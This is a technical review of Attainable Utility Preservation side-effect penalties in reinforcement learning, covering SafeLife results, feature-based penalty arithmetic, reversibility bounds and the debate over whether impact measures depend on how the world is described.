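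The researchers first attributed this decline to PPO's trouble generalizing to new levels. A reviewer objected that PPO's own results hardly got worse, and PPO's reward is indeed about the same in all four rows of the table. The published paper instead attributes the decline to the limits of a one-number code.

### More goals and a heavier penalty

The remaining settings all used eight levels and one feature.

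| Setting | Side effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, λ = 0.1 (default) | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Two goals | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four goals | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight goals | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| λ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

As expected, the agent does less of everything as the penalty weight λ increases. At λ = 5 it stops moving, which makes its perfect side effect score meaningless. The usable range is narrow, since raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the agent's reward by about 60 percent. Designers can at least notice this decline, because they can observe the task reward even where they can't observe side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley had already found that their agents became inactive under large penalties.

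Adding auxiliary goals made the agent perform worse in SafeLife, although in the 2019 gridworlds it had reduced side effects without hurting the task. The agent did slightly worse with two goals than with one. With four, it lost two thirds of the reward and caused more damage, and with eight it came almost to a standstill. Because the extra goals were rescaled copies of the first, they should have changed very little. Turner and colleagues were surprised by the result and say that explaining it would take a better understanding of the learned Q-networks.

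### Errors in the Q-network

According to the researchers, using more features gave worse results because the resulting rewards are harder to learn. Plots in their appendix show that auxiliary agents with more features improved more slowly. An agent that learns slowly ends up with a poor Q-network, and the penalty relies on that network's estimates.

One reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues objected that, if this explanation is right, the experiment changes two things at once. Adding features changes what the auxiliary goal rewards and also makes the Q-network's estimates of its value less accurate, so the two effects can't be separated using these results. The objection is sound. The sweep shows that one feature worked better than sixteen with this network and a million steps of auxiliary training, but not that one feature is a better basis for a penalty in general. Training the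 auxiliary agents until their rewards levelled off, for every Z, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Errors in the network are especially harmful because the penalty takes the absolute value of the gap in Q-values. Suppose the true gap is 0 for a harmless step and 0.5 for smashing a pattern, and the network's errors in the gap are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average absolute gap is then about 0.80 for the harmless step and 0.90 for the smashing. The agent is penalized almost as much for the harmless step as for the smashing, and only the no-op has no penalty.

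Adding goals doesn't cancel these errors, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, and it may even make matters worse. With one network, some harmless moves will have low penalties by chance, and the agent can learn to rely on them. With eight networks whose errors differ, nearly every move has about the same penalty, and standing still becomes the best choice. This guess could explain the result for eight goals, but not why four goals led to more damage than one.

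### Why one goal might be enough

One auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife. Early in 2020, before the paper, the forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation* had raised the worry that a larger world might need exponentially more auxiliary goals than the gridworlds did.

The paper explains this with the hypothesis from the gridworld experiments that optimal values are correlated across goals. If so, destroying a pattern would usually lower the value of whichever goal the designers sampled. As support, it cites earlier work in which a network trained on the values of some goals could predict the values of others.

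A reviewer found an early form of this argument unconvincing because an action can lower the average value over all goals without changing the value of one of them. How often a single goal's value will also change depends on both the goal and the action. The reviewer also proposed a test using the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal. The researchers ran it and reported the result in their NeurIPS reply. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO and did about as much damage, because changes in the value of the task reward did not correlate with side effects.

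This is the most informative of the smaller experiments. The task reward counts gray cells in blue squares, and an agent can usually still fill those squares after flattening a green pattern somewhere else. A single goal therefore protects the green cells only if its value depends on them, and the encoder's output evidently depended on them enough to do so.

### Why the penalty might help with the task

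Wainwright and Eckersley found that penalizing changes to the board almost always reduced performance, and described a trade-off between performance and safety. A penalty can't increase the reward earned by the best possible policy, which is already the maximum. But trained agents fall short of that maximum, and a penalty could improve their training.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra signal that makes a task easier to learn. Designers usually need to know the task to write one, but here the signal came from an encoder trained only on random play. The evidence is how quickly the AUP agent learned on append-still-easy, where it matched PPO after 1.4 million steps on the task, while PPO needed 2 million to level off. λ had reached only about 0.04 by then, so a fairly light penalty would have to account for the difference. The idea fits Turner's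 later warning against treating rewards as goals, since a shaping reward works by adjusting the network during training.

The sweep weakens the case that the penalty shapes learning. The default AUP agent earned 98 percent of PPO's reward in the sweep, and it earned 76 to 81 percent with one feature and more levels. If the penalty does shape learning, it does so only on some sets of levels. A direct test would be to switch the penalty off halfway through training and check whether the agent keeps its lead.

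### Open questions and later work

The paper's first open question is why one goal sufficed in SafeLife when the small crate-pushing gridworld needed about five, and why more than two did badly. The researchers also asked how much of the effect is reward shaping. They proposed training a network to estimate the gap between an action and the no-op directly, instead of subtracting two large Q-values, which is prone to error when the difference is small.

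The experiments did not include SafeLife's harder removal levels or its navigation levels, where the agent must choose between crossing fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones. The navigation levels would be a good test because the two routes look alike at first, but only damage to the green patterns lasts.

The NeurIPS reviewers asked for more comparisons, including one with a penalty based on which states the agent can still reach. The researchers replied that such a penalty is not viable in SafeLife, and that they knew of a team that had found even append-still-easy far too hard with it. One supportive reviewer thought the paper should count as a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation. The reviewers eventually agreed that the results were significant and new, and the meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but asked for the theory section to be clarified or removed.

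These experiments date from 2020, and nobody appears to have published a later run or an independent replication of the encoder method. Turner's 2022 thesis restates the same experiments and adds that calling AUP "conservative" is reasonable informally but has no formal basis. *Be Considerate* (2021), another paper on side effects, cites the single-encoder result as having worked well but does not rerun the experiment. *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, a report from the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, lists AUP among the ideas readers could try next.

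The closest follow-up was *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, October 2020), which trained a separate "safe agent" on SafeLife's step-by-step record of side effects. It then penalized the task agent when its action probabilities differed greatly from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could restrain agents on other tasks without further training, and the results held up on 100 levels that were not used in training. Unlike the encoder method, this method requires someone to define what counts as a side effect. Miret and colleagues did not run AUP for comparison, but they describe the two approaches as complementary, since a safe agent can learn from any measure of side effects.

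## How the choice of features sets the size of the penalty

An auxiliary goal protects the green cells in SafeLife only if its value depends on them, and the same holds for anything else an agent might damage. When the goal is built from learned features, the agent is penalized only for actions that change the highest total of those features it could collect, so a harmful action that leaves this total unchanged brings no penalty.

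### States that share a code

The reward for auxiliary goal i, φ_i·E(s), depends on the state s only through its code E(s), so two states with the same code earn the same reward, whatever the weights φ_i. If a room has the same code before and after a vase breaks, breaking the vase doesn't change the reward for any goal.

Two states with equal rewards can differ in value, because a state's value also depends on what the agent can do next. Suppose the code records only whether a lamp is on. Lighting the lamp changes that feature directly. Destroying the battery of an unlit lamp doesn't change the code, but the agent can no longer light the lamp, so it loses control of the feature. Breaking a vase changes neither the code nor anything the lamp depends on.

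The penalty for breaking the vase is exactly zero. After breaking it, the agent can still bring about any sequence of codes that it could have brought about after waiting, so the best total for each goal is the same in both cases. Drawing more goals from the same features can't change this, since the argument holds for all weights. A larger λ can't either, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

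*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that if the auxiliary goals come from a continuous distribution over the rewards of all states, the average penalty is zero only when the action and the no-op have identical outcomes. Breaking a vase would therefore always be penalized under such goals. With learned features, the penalty depends on how the encoder describes the room, though researchers dispute whether attainable utility depends on descriptions in general.

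### A lamp, a battery and a vase

The penalty can be very different in the three cases. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the lamp is on, the discount factor is 0.9, and the lamp is off. If the agent waits one step and then lights the lamp, its rewards start two steps from now, and their discounted total is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1.

If the agent lights the lamp at once, the total is 9, so the penalty is 0.9. Breaking the vase does not affect the lamp, so the total stays at 8.1 and the penalty is 0. If the agent destroys the battery, it can never collect anything, and the penalty is the full 8.1. The penalty for destroying the battery is therefore nine times the penalty for lighting the lamp, although only the lamp is in the code. The ratio is γ/(1−γ), so it would be about 32 at the discount factor of 0.97 used in the SafeLife experiments.

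A good argument for learned features is that an encoder doesn't have to record everything that matters, because a feature also protects whatever the agent needs to control that feature. For example, a feature that tracked widget production in a factory would protect the press, the power supply and the stock of raw material.

This protection is limited, however, by what the Q-network has learned. If the auxiliary agent never learned to light the lamp, the network would estimate a value near zero with or without the battery, so destroying the battery would incur almost no penalty.

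*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids this by having designers write the ability itself into an auxiliary utility, such as one for preserving the power supply. The penalty compares expected utilities under the agent's beliefs about the resulting state. The agent doesn't have to learn that the lamp needs a battery, as long as the designers think to account for the battery.

Adding a goal for the vase makes the penalty count breaking it. Suppose a second goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact. After waiting, the agent can collect 10. After breaking the vase, it collects only the 1 for the current step, so the gap is 9. Averaging this with the lamp goal's gap of 0 gives a penalty of 4.5.

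The second goal also halves the penalty for destroying the battery, from 8.1 to 4.05, because the battery has no effect on the vase. With a hundred goals, only one of which depends on the vase, the penalty for breaking it would be 0.09. Designers could raise λ to compensate, but that would also increase the penalty for every action that affects many goals at once.

### The sign of a feature

Flipping the sign of the lamp feature makes the agent lose 1 for every step the lamp is on. Its best policy is then to leave the lamp off, which earns 0. It can do this just as well without a battery, so the penalty for destroying the battery is 0.

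The opposite weakness appears when the agent welds the switch in the "on" position. The original lamp goal is then worth 9, the same as if the agent had only lit the lamp, so the penalty is 0.9 even though nobody can turn the lamp off again. With the flipped feature, the penalty is 9. The table gives the penalty for each action before λ is applied.

| Action | Reward for lamp on | Same goal, sign flipped | Reward for intact vase | Average of lamp-on and vase goals |
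|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Light the lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Destroy the battery | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Weld the switch on | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.45 |

A goal that rewards a high value of a feature protects the agent's ability to raise it, but does little to protect the ability to lower it. Training a variational autoencoder doesn't favour either sign, because if the encoder reverses the sign of every code, the decoder can compensate and the training score stays the same. An encoder retrained from a different random start may therefore learn the opposite sign.

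In SafeLife, whether the code rises or falls with the number of living cells could matter a great deal. If it rises, destroying a green pattern lowers the best code the agent can reach, and the penalty can be large. If it falls, the auxiliary goal is to clear the board. Destroying a pattern then only gets the agent there sooner, and the penalty mainly discourages it from creating things it can't remove. Some runs would therefore protect green cells much better than others with identical settings. One could check this by sorting the runs by whether the code rises or falls when cells disappear. The random projection of pixels would not vary in this way because all its weights are positive, so whether it rises or falls with the number of cells depends only on how bright the game draws them.

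With a single feature, adding more goals with positive weights doesn't solve the problem, because they are all rescaled copies of the same goal. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) points out that the negative multiples of the feature are also equivalent to one another. They amount to a second goal, which the larger auxiliary sets in SafeLife never included.

A simple remedy is to pair each feature with its negative. The thesis notes that the lowest total a policy can collect for a reward function is minus the best total for the negated reward function:

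$$V^{\min}_R(s) = -V^*_{-R}(s)$$

The pair therefore measures changes to both ends of the range over which the agent can move the feature. The penalty would be (8.1 + 0)/2 = 4.05 for destroying the battery and (0.9 + 9)/2 = 4.95 for welding the switch. Lighting the lamp would still incur a penalty of 0.9. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 would do something similar for longer lists of features, but would require a longer list of goals.

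### Successor features and cancellation

When a goal blends several features, gains in one can hide losses in another. Researchers who study transfer between tasks have worked out the arithmetic. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of a policy as the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows that policy. Writing ψ for this list of totals and φ for a goal's weights, they show that

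$$Q^{\pi}_{\phi}(s,a) = \phi\cdot\psi^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

Barreto and colleagues let features depend on the whole step from one state to the next, while the encoder's features depend only on the current state. In one of their examples, a manufacturer's production is stable while prices vary. The features are the goods produced and the weights are their prices, so when prices change, the manufacturer can multiply the same production forecast by the new prices.

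Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives two features a weight of 0.5 each, and an action raises the expected total of one feature by 3 and lowers that of the other by 3. The goal's value changes by 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the action gets no penalty, even though the agent's prospects have changed for both features. If each feature had its own goal, the penalty would be 3, because AUP takes the absolute value of each goal's change before averaging, which prevents cancellation between goals but not within one.

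Random weights reduce the cancellation between features that rise and features that fall, but don't remove it. If two weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average difference between them is 1/3, so changes of +3 and −3 give an expected penalty of 1. If both features fell by 3, the expected penalty would be 3. With 64 features, the expected penalty is about 5.5 if half rise by 3 and half fall by 3, compared with 96 if all of them fall by 3. A blend with positive weights roughly measures the sum of the features, so a harm that changes individual features without changing their sum gets a small penalty.

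This arithmetic is exact only for a fixed policy. An optimal value is the best result over all policies:

$$V^*_{\phi}(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \phi\cdot\psi^{\pi}(s)$$

An action can change which policy is best. Suppose that after waiting, the agent could follow plan A, with feature totals of 5 and 5, or plan B, with totals of 4 and 4. If each feature has a weight of 0.5, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. The action changes A's totals to 8 and 2, so A is still worth 5. It changes B's totals to 7 and 5, so B is now worth 6, and the best value rises from 5 to 6. When the changes to the old best plan cancel like this, the best value can rise but can't fall, because that plan is still available at its old value.

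*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes the best value, plotted against the weights, as a convex surface made of flat pieces. Each piece belongs to a policy that is best for the weights that piece covers. The cancellation is exact if the same policy is best after the action and after the no-op, but not if the action makes a different policy best.

Calculations that assume a fixed policy may describe the SafeLife experiments better than the theory of optimal values does. The Q-network estimates values for the policy that the auxiliary agent learned, so the penalty can cancel even where a better agent would have found a new plan.

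### How many goals cover Z features

Turner and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2019 as the distance between the points that the action and the no-op lead to. Each point has one coordinate per auxiliary goal, equal to that goal's optimal value, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. This raises the question of how many goals the penalty needs to detect every change in Z features.

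For a fixed policy, Z goals are enough to detect any change if no goal's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Their gaps then give Z independent equations in the Z changes, so the gaps can all be zero only if every change is zero. Random weights meet this condition with probability 1. However, the SafeLife sweep used one goal for each run with 4, 16 or 64 features, and one equation can't determine that many unknowns.

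A penalty based on optimal values may need many more auxiliary goals, because an action can remove a plan that is best for only a few of them. Suppose the agent has three plans, with feature totals of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10). The first plan is best only if the first weight is more than 7/3 of the second. With random weights between 0 and 1, this happens 21 percent of the time. An action that makes this plan impossible does not change the optimal values of the other 79 percent of goals. If the auxiliary set has five random goals, there is about a 30 percent chance that the action affects none of them.

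The number of such plans can be very large. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note that the set of policies needed to cover every weighting often grows exponentially with the number of features. Their method lets an agent recover all of these policies from a smaller set by changing the weights from state to state. Computing the values would then take less computation, but a penalty would still have to include a goal for each plan that the designers want to protect.

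A less ambitious aim is to estimate the average penalty over all the goals that designers might draw. The thesis bounds the error of this estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 185 random goals are enough to keep the error within a tenth of the maximum possible penalty with 95 percent probability, regardless of the number of states or features. But an action that takes away something few goals use may change the average by less than that, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the estimate will reflect the change.

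Successor features could make large sets of auxiliary goals practical. Turner and colleagues trained a new Q-network for a million steps for each goal. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes methods in which the features may come from an autoencoder and a single network learns the successor features of a family of policies, one for each weighting of the features. With such a network, designers could add a goal by choosing a new weighting.

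The paper's guarantee of optimal behaviour covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. Covering every such sum still leaves out other goals. Suppose the only feature is the temperature of a room, and an action breaks a heater so that it can only run at full power or not at all. The agent can still keep the room as hot or as cold as before, so the penalty is zero even if the negative of the temperature is also an auxiliary goal. But the people in the room want 20 degrees, and the penalty misses their loss because a reward for being close to 20 is not a multiple of the temperature.

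Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features best serve goals outside their own span, and finds that the same features are best for three classes of goal: reaching a random state, dense random rewards, and sparse rewards scattered at random. Ollivier judges features by how well an agent performs on these goals, assuming it stays close to a reference policy, so it's unclear whether the same features would also be best for a penalty.

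### What reversibility guarantees

Under some features, a permanent loss incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues proved an upper bound on the penalty for actions that the agent can easily reverse, and the bound holds for any auxiliary goal with rewards between 0 and 1.

Let x be the state after the action and y the state after waiting. Suppose that the agent can get from either state to the other with certainty in at most k steps. One option at x is to go to y and then act as well as possible. The agent might collect nothing on the way, and its later rewards lose value by a factor of at most γ^k, so

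$$V(x) \ge \gamma^k V(y)$$

The best conceivable value is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1−γ). Therefore

$$V(y)-V(x) \le (1-\gamma^k)\,V(y) \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The same argument with x and y exchanged limits the gain. At γ = 0.97, an action that takes ten steps to reverse can change the value of a state by at most 8.75, compared with a maximum of 33.3 for any action. The gap in Q-values is γ times the gap in state values, so the penalty is at most 8.5. Multiplied by the default λ of 0.1, that is 0.85 points, while a new cell in a blue goal square earns three. If the agent needs a hundred steps to reverse the action, the bound on the change in value rises to 31.7, which barely limits the penalty.

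Lighting the lamp takes one step to reverse, so at γ = 0.9 the bound on the penalty is 0.9, and the actual penalty is the same. If the agent instead throws the battery where retrieving it takes ten steps, the attainable value of the lamp goal falls from 8.1 to 2.8. That penalty is 5.3, a little under the bound of 5.9.

The proof of the reversibility bound requires that the agent can get from the result of acting to the result of waiting, and back again. Suppose the battery is about to fall into a river and the agent catches it. The agent can undo this at any time by throwing the battery in, but if it waits instead, it can't get the battery back. The bound therefore doesn't apply, and the penalty for catching the battery is 8.1, the same as for destroying a safe one.

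The proof is stated in terms of whole states, but a weaker condition is enough for goals built from features. The agent only has to reach a state from which it can bring about the same codes as it could from y. This matters in a game like SafeLife, where patterns keep changing and returning to exactly the same state may be impossible. It also explains why breaking the vase adds no penalty. Measured by the lamp feature, a broken vase takes zero steps to undo, so k = 0 and the bound is zero.

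The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the encoder's codes can be negative or greater than 1, so the bound has to grow in proportion to the range of the rewards. If codes range from −2 to 2, the bound for ten steps is 35 instead of 8.75. The scale of the features therefore sets the size of the penalty even for harmless moves.

Blending features also changes the scale of the goal. If 64 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a goal with random weights between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 4.6. Since the final λ was the same for every Z, the agent with 64 features would have faced the heavier penalty based on scale alone. This is evidence against the idea that the one-feature agent did less damage because its penalty was stronger, unless most of the 64 features had collapsed or the auxiliary agent had learned little control over them. On eight levels,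 the 64-feature agent earned less reward than the one-feature agent and did slightly more damage, as one would expect if its penalty was heavy but poorly targeted.

Turner and colleagues cite the bound to support the claim that AUP "theoretically applies penalty in proportion to irreversibility". The proof shows that easily reversed actions get small penalties, but not that irreversible ones get large penalties. Permanently smashing the vase gets a penalty of 0 under the lamp goal, and so does destroying the battery once the sign is flipped.

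For random rewards over whole states, the thesis proves that, as the discount factor approaches 1, an action that cuts off a set of the agent's long-run options has a larger average penalty than one that cuts off only part of that set. The proof requires every lost option to be the best one for some of the goals. Features break that condition whenever the lost options have the same feature codes as options that remain.

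The thesis also has a short appendix on goals built from features, but its result concerns power and doesn't give a minimum penalty either. The appendix starts from the same observation as the lamp example, that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of features chooses between outcomes by their features alone. In the thesis, a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one if exchanging some outcomes for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger. The appendix proves that the features of the larger set then contain a copy of the features of the smaller one, provided that an exchange of features mirrors the exchange of outcomes.

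This helps show when goals over features will tend to favour the larger set, but it doesn't measure how much an action changes the value of any goal. With a single feature it shows even less, because there is no other feature to exchange it with. The condition then holds only if the exchanged outcomes have identical codes, so the auxiliary goal doesn't distinguish between them.

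## Does attainable utility depend on how the world is described?

Turner at first claimed that the choice of description should hardly matter. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists properties that a measure of an agent's impact ought to have, and claims that AUP has two that bear on learned features. AUP should give the same answer whatever ontology (list of the kinds of things in the world) the designers use, and it should need no information about what people want. If both claims held for the goals in SafeLife, it would matter little what the encoder had learned. Krakovna, Filan and the researcher Stuart Armstrong all objected, and the two sides were closer by the end.

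### Goals over what the agent senses

To measure changes to the world, designers need a list of possible states and a rule for which differences between them count. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how much harder each state is to reach after an action than after doing nothing. No agent can put every atom back where it was, so designers also have to decide when two states are similar enough to count as the same. Turner doubted that any simple rule could determine this.

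The 2018 version of AUP does not use the list. It defines goals over histories, which are records of everything the agent has done and sensed. A goal can be any computable function that gives each history a score between 0 and 1, for instance by counting blue pixels in the agent's camera images. The agent needs a model that predicts its own observations, but nobody has to tell it what objects exist. A robot could score as well on the blue-pixel goal by covering its lens with blue film as by finding a blue wall. Turner accepts this because the goals serve only to measure how much the agent could bring about.

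The rest of the argument is that almost any goal will do for that purpose. Running out of energy hurts the pursuit of nearly every goal, and gaining money or computing power helps it, so Turner describes power as a common currency. A theorem in the same post proves part of this. If an action makes it easier for the agent to reach a history that its own goal scores highly, any other goal that scores that history highly also becomes easier to achieve, so the agent can't change its prospects for one goal alone. However, the theorem covers the set of all computable goals and doesn't guarantee that a handful of sampled goals will include one whose prospects change.

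Turner also argues that if an action is a big deal from almost anyone's point of view, the reason must be simple, so many goals will share it. A reason is simple if a short computer program can express it. Program length depends on the programming language, so even this argument involves a choice of description, although the choice matters less for long programs.

### The unreachable shell

Turner's best example compares two choices. One rotates a huge shell of the universe by 180 degrees, so far away that nobody can ever reach it. The other ruins the planet, sparing only what the person choosing needs to survive. The rotation makes every state the person could have reached permanently unreachable, because each had the shell in its old position. Relative reachability therefore treats the rotation as the largest possible impact. Attainable utility barely changes after the rotation, because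 the person could never have done anything with the shell, but it drops sharply when the planet is ruined. Nearly everyone would agree that ruining the planet has the greater impact.

A household version of the example replaces the shell with a wall that someone paints yellow and can't repaint for a long time. Painting the wall puts every state with an unpainted wall out of reach. Turner supposes that each auxiliary goal gives random weights to the pixels the agent sees and adds up the weighted values over time. Even if one of these goals scores yellow badly, the agent can look at another part of the room, so the paint has little effect on its attainable utility. The random-projection agent in SafeLife later used almost exactly this kind of goal.

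In 2019 Turner added a thought experiment in which someone who has forgotten what anything is made of, but can still get through the day, receives a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that the bonus feels as important to this person as it would to someone who knows about atoms. If so, people judge an event's impact by how much it changes their ability to get what they want, not by comparing detailed states of the world.

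Turner limited the claim to descriptions that can represent what a person cares about, which rules out ridiculous ones, such as treating everything as a single state. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, showed why this condition matters by distinguishing Turner's theory from AUP, the method. In the theory, impact on a person is a change in how well that person's own goals can be met, and those goals already contain the distinctions the person cares about. AUP has no access to those goals and uses stand-ins, which aren't guaranteed to draw the same distinctions.

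### Green vases and blue vases

Krakovna worked out what the condition requires. The account has four levels, each computed from the one before:

- microstates, such as the exact arrangement of every quark;
- observations, such as the pixels in a picture;
- a representation, which sorts observations into groups and treats each group as one state;
- features, which describe each group by several separate properties.

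No useful measure can give the same answer for every representation, because one possible representation puts all observations in a single group, and then no action has any impact. Krakovna therefore defines a measure as representation-invariant if it gives the same answer for all representations that are consistent with the true reward, meaning what people really want. A representation is consistent with the true reward if it never groups together two situations that people value differently.

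Suppose people want a vase in the room and don't care about its colour. The coarsest representation that passes has two groups, vase and no vase. A goal that rewards having a vase still works in a finer representation that separates green vases from blue ones, because it gives both the same reward. But if designers start from the finer representation and draw a random reward for each state, a green vase might get a reward of 0.9 and a blue one 0.2. An agent that permanently painted the green vase blue would then incur a penalty, although nobody had lost anything they wanted.

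Krakovna concluded that attainable utility is invariant to how the world is described only when designers define its goals over the coarsest representation consistent with the true reward. Relative reachability is invariant under the same condition if it counts sets of states, such as "any state with a vase", instead of single states. On this account, attainable utility depends on the description as much as this version of relative reachability does. Shah similarly argued that relative reachability could also ignore the yellow wall if it used suitable features of the state.

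The coarse representation only has to supply the rewards, because the agent can use a finer one to predict consequences, such as those of a dead lamp battery. But the condition is hard to meet, because anyone who could write down the right groups would already know which differences matter to people, and designers turn to AUP because they can't specify the true reward.

### What "most goals" means

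Filan argued that the distribution from which designers draw the goals is in effect a representation, and that if it differs too much from the one people care about, the penalty will either stop the agent from doing anything substantial or fail to discourage unwanted effects. Filan had no central example in mind when Turner asked.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem that a state with more options has more power for most reward functions. "Most" is defined by taking any assignment of rewards to states and forming all the variants that give the same rewards to the states in a different order. Across these variants, the state with more options has more power at least as often as it has less. The count therefore depends on what the states are.

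Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, to a room with a vase that it can paint green or blue, or right, to a room that is empty except for dust. Each goal rewards exactly one state. If the description has one state per room, one goal favours each side. If it records the colour of the vase, two goals out of three favour the left. If it also records ten patterns into which the agent could sweep the dust, ten goals out of twelve favour the right. The theorem holds under all three descriptions, but the side with more power changes.

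Other measures of power have the same difficulty. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures people's power, rather than the agent's, by counting the goals a person could attain. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two outcomes is worth 1 bit. If a finer description splits those two outcomes into eight, and the person can choose among them, the figure rises to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that goals defined as single states would behave badly when the world model becomes more detailed, and they define goals as sets of states instead.

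In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) require that adding a goal nobody can attain should leave a person's power unchanged. That deals with the distant shell, since goals about its position add nothing to a person's power. They considered further axioms about refining the model but left them out because the notation would be too complicated, so how the measure should respond to a finer description remains open.

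Defining goals over observations still requires a choice of description, because someone has to decide which signals count as the agent's observations, and so where the boundary between the agent and its surroundings lies. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Two robots with the same abilities, one with a colour camera and one with a microphone, would have different sets of possible goals.

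### The air molecules

Krakovna's list of concerns in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a forum thread that Turner started in April 2019, begins with a more practical objection. In the real world, people don't care about most of the differences between states, such as heat flows and the positions of air molecules. Random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of these.

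We can calculate the size of the problem in a small case. Suppose the agent can paint a green vase blue or break it, and can undo neither. Each state in the description gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent is so patient that only the best state it can reach and stay in matters. If there are n states it can reach and stay in, its power is n/(n+1), as in the earlier examples of 1/2 and 2/3. Painting and breaking only remove options, so the average penalty is proportional to the power lost.

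| States in the description | Power lost by painting | Power lost by breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, broken | 0 | 0.167 |
| Green, blue, broken | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Green, blue, 100 patterns of shards | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

In the last row, the agent can arrange the shards into any of 100 patterns, and for nearly every goal, the best outcome is one of those patterns. The agent therefore loses almost no power by breaking the vase. It would lose about twenty times as much by throwing away a tool that it needed for thirty of the patterns. Raising λ can't fix this, because the penalty for breaking the vase would still be smaller than the penalty for throwing away the tool.

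In the same thread, Filan goes further and argues that any plan involving switching on a computer to do something important will change the movement of the air and eventually the weather. People will do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. Filan found it hard to see how an impact measure could handle these changes without a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is.

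Turner replied that the version of AUP meant for the real world does not reward states, so arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves affect its behaviour. A camera can't see molecules, so goals defined over its pictures can't depend on their positions. Krakovna agreed that limited senses would help, but pointed out that people also care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room, which an agent with human-level senses would miss along with the air molecules.

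Turner also asked about an auxiliary set with only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on. Krakovna agreed that the objection doesn't apply to this goal, because it isn't random. The goal is also about as neutral as possible, since it requires no description of the world beyond whether the agent is running. But it protects very little else. An agent that ruined the planet but spared what it needed to keep running would be just as able to survive, so it would incur no penalty for the action that attainable utility was supposed to recognize as more serious. Turner hopes that an agent would have to gain power before it could do so much damage, and that this gain would change how well it could achieve the goal.

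### The bucket of water

In Armstrong's example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool. In front of the robot is a bucket of water whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Whether the robot can reverse this depends on what people value about the water. If only the quantity matters, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it.

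Armstrong argues that always avoiding the bucket isn't a solution, because almost any action does irreparable harm under some goal. An agent that refused such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when people don't care about the water and avoid it when they do. Only their preferences distinguish the two cases.

Turner answered that not kicking the bucket carries no real risk, and that it matters more whether the agent takes control away from people. As long as it doesn't, they can still get it to do what they want. This lowers the standard from avoiding side effects to avoiding catastrophes. Wei Dai, another contributor to the 2019 thread, had already noted that AUP seemed to aim at this lower standard, and thought that nobody could then safely use such an agent for ordinary tasks such as inventing a better widget.

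A commenter on Armstrong's example made a better case for AUP. For most goals, the exact water doesn't matter, so kicking the bucket and refilling it leaves their value almost unchanged. If a goal needs the special mixture, its value falls by roughly the effort needed to remake the mixture. The penalty is therefore larger when the mixture is harder to remake, and also when it is more useful, because more goals depend on it. The agent doesn't need to be told about human preferences to make these distinctions.

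That argument works well for the industrial bucket, because cost and usefulness are facts about the world that many goals depend on. It fails in the widow's case. Nobody can recreate the bath water, but hardly any goal depends on it, so the average penalty would be close to zero. The argument also assumes that the goals depend on what is in the buckets, and goals built from learned features may not.

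### Can an impact measure be neutral about values?

Shah thought it hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful work. Researchers had concentrated on the first two requirements, and Shah expected they would eventually have to face a strong trade-off with the third. By 2021 Krakovna largely agreed, telling AXRP that a measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values.

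Krakovna did not see this as a reason to give up, because a measure only has to need less information about human preferences than learning all of them would. Armstrong agreed, arguing that people with very different values can often share a view of what counts as low impact, so a measure should need some of their preferences but not all. Designers could supply this information through the representation or by giving more weight to the goals that matter most.

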